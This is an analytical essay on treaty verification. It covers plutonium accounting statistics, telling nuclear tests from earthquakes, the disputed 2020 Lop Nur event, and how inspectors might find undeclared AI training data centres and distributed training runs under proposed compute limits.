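The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A very large commercial reprocessing plant would extract about 8,000 kg a year from spent reactor fuel. If it measured that plutonium with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg, the alarm level for a 5 per cent false alarm rate would be about 132 kg.

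If somebody diverts 8 kg, the detection probability is Φ(8/80 − 1.645), or about 6 per cent. The test also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of years without diversion, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, little better than raising alarms at random.

A lower alarm level does not solve this. With z set to zero, the test would detect 54 per cent of such diversions, but it would also accuse an honest plant every other year. Only a smaller error helps much:

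| Error as share of annual flow | Standard error | Chance of detecting 8 kg | Diversion detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 0.3% | 24 kg | 9% | 79 kg |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |

To detect 8 kg 95 per cent of the time, the inspectors need a standard error of about 2.4 kg. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure material without damaging it, for example by counting neutrons, have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 per cent. Laboratory analysis of samples typically achieves 0.1 to 1 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent, the inspectors would probably miss the diversion.

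Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* uses two bell curves to explain the difficulty, one for a normal plant and one for a plant losing material. In the 1 per cent plant, the curves overlap almost completely. A MUF of 132 kg, the alarm level, is only 1.17 times as likely with an 8 kg diversion as without one.

### Random error and bias

Measuring more often helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel. Averaging does not remove the bias of a scale that reads 1 per cent high all year.

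The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kg. If each month's error is independent, the error over a year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. If the same bias affects every month, the yearly error is 80 kg. The earlier calculation pessimistically assumed that all the error was bias. With independent errors, the annual balance would detect a loss of 8 kg about 10 per cent of the time, which is better but still poor.

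The difference grows over longer periods. Somebody who takes 8 kg a year for ten years removes 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With independent errors, a balance over the whole decade would detect the loss about 29 per cent of the time. With pure bias, the standard error also grows tenfold, to 800 kg, so the chance of detection is still 6 per cent.

Bias also gives the operator an innocent explanation for a steady loss. If a plant seems to lose 40 kg every year, its engineers may reasonably conclude that a scale is wrong and adjust for the error. If 8 kg of that loss was actually diverted, the adjustment hides the diversion too, unless somebody checks the scale against a known weight.

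### Balances every month

An annual balance may also reveal a diversion too late. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion in roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, although it may accept a longer delay in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Converting separated plutonium takes days or weeks. Monthly balances would give much earlier warning.

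Monthly balances improve sensitivity only slightly if the annual false alarm rate is held at 5 per cent. If somebody takes all 8 kg in one month, that month's balance has about a 33 per cent chance of detecting it at a 5 per cent false alarm rate per test. But twelve such tests a year give an honest plant a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the annual rate at 5 per cent, the inspectors have to raise the alarm threshold, z, to about 2.63. The chance of an alarm in a year with a sudden 8 kg diversion is then 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single annual balance with the same independent errors.

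The monthly tests are worse than the annual balance at detecting slow diversion. If a diverter takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month, at least one monthly test raises an alarm in about 7 per cent of years, compared with 10 per cent for the annual balance, because each monthly test covers only that month's losses.

Sequential tests correct this by carrying the evidence forward. One common method is the cumulative sum:

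new sum = old sum + this month's MUF − allowance, or zero if that is negative

The inspectors raise an alarm when the sum passes a limit. If nobody is diverting material, the allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero, but a steady loss larger than the allowance makes it climb. Suppose the monthly error is 0.67 kg, a tenth of what it was before, and a diverter takes 0.67 kg each month. With an allowance of 0.33 kg and a limit of 2.7 kg, the test gives a false alarm about once in 28 years. It detects the diversion after a little over eight months on average, by which time the diverter has taken about 5.6 kg.

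With the original 1 per cent error, the same monthly loss is a tenth of the standard error, so no method of combining the balances detects it quickly. Frequent balances also have practical limits. An operator may have to stop or flush part of the plant to measure its contents, and the error in that measurement does not shrink when the period is shorter. Consecutive balances share a stock count, so an overestimate at the end of March lowers March's MUF and raises April's. A test that treats the two months as independent therefore has the wrong false alarm rate.

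### Seals, cameras and plant design

These tests all depend on the books not being falsified. A diverter who controls the books can overstate the closing stock by the amount taken, which brings the MUF back to zero. Inspectors therefore measure some of the material themselves. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they look first for missing items, then for items with a substantial part missing, then for small shortfalls.

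Sample size matters a great deal when looking for missing items. Suppose a store is supposed to hold 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, but four are empty. Inspectors who weigh 100 cans at random have about a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can, and for a 95 per cent chance they must weigh more than half the store. If the same 8 kg is missing in equal parts from every can, inspectors can test any can, but each is short by only 8 grams, or 0.4 per cent, so they need laboratory analysis rather than a scale.

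Seals and cameras reduce this work. If the seal on a can is intact, inspectors can usually rely on the last measurement. A camera at a doorway can record a container leaving whether the plant handles 80 kg or 8,000 kg a year. The IAEA's definition of detection probability takes these measures into account, since it covers the chance that safeguards activities as a whole will lead to detection.

If seals and cameras had an independent 80 per cent chance of catching a diversion, adding the 6 per cent chance from the material balance would raise the total to only about 81 per cent. But the 80 per cent is much harder to justify than the 6. Inspectors can estimate a scale's error by weighing known samples, but nobody has a representative sample of attempts to get past a camera. Cameras also fail for innocent reasons, and inspectors then have to measure the material again, with the same errors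 as before.

The inspectors compare the plant's drawings with the building to decide where to put the cameras. This is easiest during construction, before concrete covers the pipes and radiation keeps people out of the process cells. They need to return whenever the owner changes the plant. Even a perfect design check misses material that never enters the declared plant, and a second, secret plant does not appear in the declared plant's material balance.

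### Telling explosions from earthquakes

A nuclear test lasts a fraction of a second, so monitors get one chance to record it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already has 307 of 337 planned facilities operating, which monitor shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces in the atmosphere.

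*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the organisation's standard seismic method. Software compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds weaker events but also picks up more noise. Groups of sensors help because a real signal reaches all of them, while the noise differs from one to the next. Adding together the recordings from 16 sensors can improve sensitivity by a factor of √16, or 4, though the gain is smaller in practice.

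Kitov counts more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 in the organisation's catalogue for the area around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. The catalogue seems complete only down to about magnitude 4. To find weaker events, he compared recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with those of earlier events nearby, a method that can reduce the detection threshold about tenfold. He found 30 events in an area where the catalogue listed one for those days.

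Twenty of the 30 events fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, the afternoon and evening in Xinjiang. Earthquakes happen at any hour, so an even spread would have put about 11 in that period. Kitov attributes most of the events to open-pit mining and other industry. His software produced the list automatically, and an analyst might reject some entries.

To distinguish explosions from earthquakes, seismologists compare the compressional and shear waves from an event. An explosion pushes outwards on the rock in all directions, which mainly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake occurs when two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves. For larger events, seismologists also use surface waves, which are usually weaker for an explosion than for an earthquake of similar size. In small events, surface waves are too weak to detect above the background noise.

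A reliable depth estimate is good evidence for distinguishing an earthquake from a nuclear test, because nobody can place a bomb 10 kilometres underground. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, mentions an event on 22 June 2020 that the US Geological Survey placed at that depth, about 200 kilometres from the test site. Kitov's catalogue lists what appears to be the same event, at the same minute, with a depth of zero.

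Seismologists can also compare an event with past recordings. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* that the waveforms of a magnitude 4.8 event close to the site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. This comparison requires recordings of both earthquakes and tests, as well as a strong enough signal. The first judgement can also be wrong. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, in 1997 the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian test.

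Mining blasts are harder to exclude because they are also explosions, so a high ratio of compressional to shear waves does not distinguish them from a bomb. Miners often fire a row of charges a fraction of a second apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the signal, and they usually work near the surface. At long range, a weak signal may show neither the pattern nor the depth.

### Detection limits and underground cavities

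The CTBTO (2026) said on 6 February 2026 that its network could detect nuclear explosions with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Monitors may do far better at well-studied sites. In a 2020 report, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought that recordings of past tests might help detect new ones with yields down to a few tonnes or less (cited in Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

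These figures apply to explosions in close contact with the rock. In a large cavity, the blast pressure spreads over a wide wall, so more of the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the seismic waves are weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study cited by Liang, the strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield 70-fold, but the expected factor in harder rock was only 20 to 40. Kitov adds that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like spaces have shown factors of about 5 to 10.

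A 1,000-tonne test in a suitable rock cavity would therefore look like one of 25 to 50 tonnes, and in a tunnel like one of 100 to 200 tonnes. Both ranges are below the CTBTO's 500 tonnes. According to the Academy, a state could use tests below 100 tonnes to check a weapon's safety and develop simple low-yield devices, and tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes to work on better designs.

Decoupling requires a large cavity. Kitov thinks one about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of roughly 1,000 tonnes of TNT equivalent. Its volume is about 33,500 cubic metres, so digging it would mean removing some 87,000 tonnes of rock, or about 4,400 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. The required volume grows roughly in proportion to the yield. In their decoupling experiments, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided the digging by using cavities left by earlier nuclear explosions. This would not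 help a state avoid detection much, because the first explosion is easy to detect. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock. Thick salt contains it better, but many places have no suitable deposit.

In a mining area, the excavation for a small underground nuclear test and the blast itself could both be mistaken for mining. Monitors there have to look for evidence that mining would not produce, such as radioactive gas or a blast unlike the mine's usual ones.

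### Three inspections or seven

When distant instruments cannot identify an event, inspectors can visit the site. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and disagreed over how many inspections to allow. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections to settle doubtful cases, though each visit might also give them a chance to spy.

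Suppose there are 100 unidentified events a year, one of them a test, and the inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections would give them a 3 per cent chance of visiting the test, and the extra four would raise it to 7 per cent. If five of the events were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 14 per cent with three inspections and 31 per cent with seven.

If better seismology reduces the unidentified events from 100 to 20, three inspections have a 15 per cent chance of reaching a single test, about twice the chance that seven inspections have with 100 events. On these numbers, better instruments would improve the odds more than raising the quota from three inspections to seven. Inspectors would choose the most suspicious events first, so the real chances were probably higher than these figures, which assume random choice.

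Daley says that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he describes how the two sides of the American debate argued about decoupling. Opponents of a ban assumed that the Soviet Union could dig a suitable cavity and contain the debris, while supporters stressed how difficult that would be and what would happen if someone noticed. Decoupling was a real technique, but knowing the detection limit did not settle how much cheating a treaty could tolerate.

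Disputes over the quota and other issues kept the negotiators from agreeing on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect these tests fairly well from a distance. Underground tests, which were the most likely to require visits, remained legal and continued.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide them and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified. Earlier US reports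 had only expressed concern.

That same day, the CTBTO said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

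Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at Lop Nur. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he also said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts.

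That day the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18 UTC. It said both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which it can identify a test, and that it could not determine their cause with confidence from the data. This is compatible with its first statement, because a network can detect an event without being able to identify it. Two events are harder to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates for them are about 59 kilometres apart, although the location of such weak signals is very uncertain.

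NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, analysed the signal independently. It found compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The size of the event does not decide the matter either. Seismologists often relate magnitude to yield in hard rock with the formula

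magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes)

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes, though the formula is uncertain for events this small. If a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be roughly 110 to 220 tonnes, which is large enough to be useful and close to what DiNanno described. But an ordinary blast of a few tonnes with no cavity could produce the same magnitude, as could a very small earthquake. Almost any weak signal is consistent with a larger secret test that was decoupled, so the weakness of this one is not evidence that China used decoupling.

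The ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to a column published by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The smallest produced ground motion about 140 times as large as the 2020 event did. Recordings of such tests are an imperfect guide to what a tiny test in a cavity would look like.

Satellite images add little. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible traces. They also think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang says China's past tests there were in granite or other types of rock. That matters more than the salt lake, because decoupling depends on the rock around the cavity. If Liang is right, the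 Academy's factor of 20 to 40 is a better guide than 70.

The strength of this evidence depends on how American analysts found the event. Kitov's 30 events in three days came from an area of about 580,000 square kilometres. If such events were spread evenly, around 49 a year would occur within 50 kilometres of the test site, with at least one on about 13 per cent of days. His events were clustered in places already known for earthquakes or industry, so the true rate around the site is probably lower. If secret intelligence had already pointed to 22 June, an explosion-like signal there on that day would be fairly strong evidence. If analysts had searched years of recordings for something suspicious, they would have had many small events to choose from, and finding one would be much weaker evidence. The public statements do not make clear which of these happened.

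Even a confirmed explosion might not have been nuclear. PISM points out that the signal could have come from a large conventional blast or a subcritical experiment, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty permits both. Rodgers and Bermudez raise the possibility that a safety test accidentally produced a small nuclear yield, as happened in some American experiments in the 1950s. On the public evidence, an explosion of some kind is quite plausible, but the claim that it was nuclear depends mostly on information that Washington has not released.

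The test ban treaty allows on-site inspections in disputes like this one, but only once it is in force. In the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Chernenko that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries had rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia, at a site with planted evidence.

The United States has also tried to learn what a hidden test would look like. On 30 September 2026, it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test. Such experiments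 give seismologists the kind of recording they lacked for 2020, though seismic waves may travel somewhat differently through rock in Nevada than through rock in Xinjiang.

*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the United States was pressing China to allow reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Visits to test sites could make a future test harder to hide, but might reveal little about any test in 2020. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for at the surface decay within weeks or months, so after six years inspectors would probably have to enter the right tunnel or drill into it.

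## Finding undeclared data centres among ordinary buildings

Unlike a nuclear test, a data centre that trains a large AI model has to draw electricity and shed heat for weeks or months, so observers have far longer to notice it. But many other large buildings use a lot of power, and thousands of legitimate data centres look much like a secret one.

### Proposed limits on training

The search would matter most if governments agreed to limit AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the strictest proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24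 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is about a quarter of the computation the paper gives for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. MIRI's is one of four that set a ceiling, and the other three put it at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

The draft treaty also requires owners to keep any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. If each chip delivers 10^15 useful operations a second, which is optimistic, 16 of them need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand need 12 days, and 10,000 need just over a day. The treaty's timetable follows these figures. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The IAEA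 sets its deadlines for detecting a diversion on a similar principle.

Existing laws are much looser. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones as of May 2026. The European Union requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California requires developers who exceed 10^26 FLOP to report incidents and disclose safety information. An American executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP until it ended in January 2025. None of these rules caps the size of a training run, but a government might still want to find a rival's secret data centre for its own security.

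### Power, cooling and heat

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts (MW). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150 MW including servers and network equipment, and up to 200 MW with newer, denser chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which implies 120 MW for 100,000.

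An electricity supply of that size needs equipment that analysts can recognise from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the usual features: transformers and steel frames in a concrete yard, and rows of backup generators along the main hall. A warehouse may be just as large, but it has loading bays around its edges. These patterns come mostly from American sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and they vary. In hot countries, for example, the transformers may be indoors.

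Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is another sign of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this equipment changes with the data centre's size. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, so one would be unusual on a building that small. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

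This is why Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW and doubtful below it. The only direct test they cite used an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range, which includes the 6 MW site with 5,000 H100s. The sample also may not have included any data centres that someone had tried to hide.

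Electricity records offer a separate check because most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's demand is nearly flat. At 10 megawatts, an observer would have to distinguish a hidden site from an estimated 335 to 1,325 known data centres worldwide, as well as smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of customers with roughly that demand. Infrared images can show that a building gives off a lot of heat, but a foundry does too.

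Recognising a data centre in a chosen photograph is easier than searching a country for one, and FAS considers optical images poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, one of which hides a cluster. If analysts using images wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others, they have about 1,000 false alarms. If electricity records then clear 95 per cent of those, about 50 remain, few enough to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, which would justify multiplying the two error rates. But a refrigerated warehouse has big chillers and runs them day and night, so it would probably resemble a data centre in both.

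### Construction and purchases

A data centre is easier to notice while it is being built. According to FAS, it usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation. During that time, satellites can photograph the cleared ground, the foundations, the steel frame and the arrival of cooling and electrical equipment. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may indicate how many rows of racks the building will hold.

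FAS followed the construction of a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that its steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. This suggests outsiders can check a developer's claims about a known site quite closely. It is weaker evidence of whether they would have found an unannounced one, though satellite archives let analysts go back through years of construction once they suspect a building.

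A site that generates its own electricity can avoid the power company's records, but its generators may reveal it. In 2024 local authorities offered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. Detecting the extra turbines was easier than finding an undeclared site, because the location of Colossus was public and observers could compare the photographs with the permitted number.

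Purchases can also lead investigators to a site that does not stand out in satellite images. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining the public statements and private records of the companies that supply them. Import records exposed Al Hakam in much the same way. AI chips have fewer uses than transformers and chillers, which have many innocent buyers, so chip sales records should produce fewer false alarms.

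### The chip balance

An inspectorate could compare the number of chips manufacturers have made with the number whose owners it knows. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry:

chips without a traced owner = chips produced − chips traced to an owner

Manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, which include smaller known companies and unknown ones.

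An untraced chip is one whose owner Epoch could not identify from public information. It may belong to a university or a small cloud company that would readily declare it, or it may be in a distributor's warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

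A million H100s in one place would need well over a gigawatt of power, and satellites would almost certainly reveal a site that size. A limit of a million H100s is more worrying if the chips are spread out, since it would allow 100 sites of 10,000 each.

The true figure could also be higher than a million, because tracing a chip to a company shows who owns it but not where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of all chips, about 3 million, though Epoch did not look for smaller sites. A known company could put some of its chips in an undeclared building, perhaps on its government's orders. Records might also still list a smuggled chip under its first buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

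The balance would have to be extremely precise to enforce a low ceiling on training. An H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so 80 of them, or 0.0004 per cent of the chips produced, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 8,000 chips, or 0.04 per cent. In the plutonium example, the missing 8 kg was a larger share, 0.1 per cent of the plant's annual flow, and was already hard to detect.

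Chips have one advantage over plutonium in that inspectors can count them, as they count sealed fuel assemblies. Errors in the balance come from incomplete sales records, resales and scrapped hardware, and better record-keeping could greatly reduce these errors.

### Disguised, underground and underwater sites

Ordinary industrial buildings present the fewest obstacles to hiding a data centre of the three kinds of site that Teague and colleagues compare. Equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, and staff can come and go without attracting attention. However, inspectors may still detect the data centre by checking the site's output. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminium smelters, because they use about as much electricity as a large data centre. A smelter needs roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal, so one that draws 150 MW all year should produce about 94,000 tonnes,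 or about 13 lorry loads a day at 20 tonnes each. If hardly any metal leaves, inspectors have good reason to visit.

This test doesn't work on a cover business that ships nothing, such as an ordinary data centre. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity data centres used in 2024. A building supposedly used to host company websites would have the substation, chillers and guards an AI cluster needs, and only someone who went inside could tell the difference. A state might also hide a cluster in a closed-off part of a data centre it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

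An underground site hides the building but still has to get rid of the heat. Removing 150 MW with air that warms by 15°C would take about 8,000 cubic metres of air a second. Water could do it with less than 4 cubic metres a second, but that is still the flow of a small river. An observer can look for vents, warm outflow and excavated rock. Much of this will look normal at a working mine, and a 10 MW site needs only a fifteenth as much cooling. Sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but only from close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

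Data centres can also be built underwater. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates underwater data centres commercially. These sites are very small compared with a frontier training cluster. Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

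Once such a site is running, its heat is hard to detect. The warming of the water is approximately

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Releasing 200 MW of heat into the sea would warm the water by about 0.3°C if the heat spread across a width of 100 metres and mixed through a depth of 10 metres, with a current of 0.17 metres a second. Sea temperatures vary naturally by at least that much. In a calm lake, 150 MW could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be easier to notice. Transformers also hum, but a microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

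Construction is much easier to detect. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skills as building large pressure-proof capsules. An observer can therefore watch a short list of ships and yards. But this helps only if somebody is watching during the work, and a cable laid before an agreement might have gone unnoticed.

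Ships would have to return to an underwater data centre for repairs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Fewer than 1 per cent of Microsoft's underwater servers failed, but they had none of the chips used for AI training, and the optical connections in a training cluster would still need cleaning and replacing. An operator could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would be very expensive. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a much less likely choice than buildings or mines, where technicians can walk in. Even in those places, a cluster needs regular deliveries of replacement parts and visits by specialists for as long as it runs.

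### Training across many small sites

A developer may be able to split training across several smaller sites instead of using one large one. In ordinary training, many chips work on different pieces of data and exchange their proposed changes to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. With DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site keeps its own copy of the model and takes a number of steps alone before the sites average their changes. If they average every 20 steps, they communicate a twentieth as often as in ordinary training. Compressing the changes reduces the traffic further, and an ordinary broadband connection may then be enough.

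The method wastes computation. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned, especially when there are many copies. A small site also has little memory, so the developer may have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate these losses. It assumes that every site stays within the proposed limit of 16 H100s and that the run lasts about two years. The last column shows how much computation an efficient run in a single data centre would need to match the model's quality.

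| Computation used | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(The first run slightly exceeds its target, so its equivalent is larger than the nominal figure.)

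Rahman concludes that developers could break every existing or proposed compute threshold this way and produce models as capable as current frontier ones. The claim about thresholds is well supported for the lower ones. The claim about capability is doubtful, because the largest run in the table is equivalent to about a third of the computation Epoch estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the hardware cost more than a hundredfold but the equivalent computation only about threefold. Rahman considers the quality adjustment behind these equivalent figures too harsh for models trained moderately past the efficient point, but the largest run goes about 50 times past it.

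The larger figures are also extrapolations. The biggest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the lowest ceiling. Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulator applies them to up to 250 times as many. The results could prove too pessimistic if methods improve, and Covenant-72B exceeded several of the simulator's original assumptions.

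Using more sites makes discovery more likely. If each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure during the run, the chance that investigators find at least one is about 2 per cent with 2 sites, 29 per cent with 34, and nearly 100 per cent with 625. Finding one may not end the run, since newer methods allow it to continue after losing some sites. But the discovered site's staff, suppliers and bank records may lead investigators to the others.

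MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that an illicit training network would be very unlikely to stay secret. The argument relies on an initial search for existing chips, short-notice inspections and the many technicians who might report the operation. It also assumes tens of thousands of sites, far more than any run in Rahman's table, so it is much weaker for a run that needs only 2 or 34. MIRI also proposes that clusters with a lot of memory must register even if their computing speed is below the limit. MIRI says this would nearly double a violator's costs and mean the violator needed five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper puts the extra cost at about 50 per cent for a 10^25 FLOP run.

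A state would probably do better with medium-sized sites than tiny ones. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a training run across 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and suggest that a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more. Each site would use about 6 MW, below the level at which satellite detection is known to work. Investigators would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site if each had about a 14 per cent chance of being exposed.

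### Tracking chips or finding buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips while monitoring the construction of data centres. A state that already had the chips could probably hide 5,000 of them, but getting them is harder because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. An inspectorate could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and a treaty could stop production at any factory that refused to take part.

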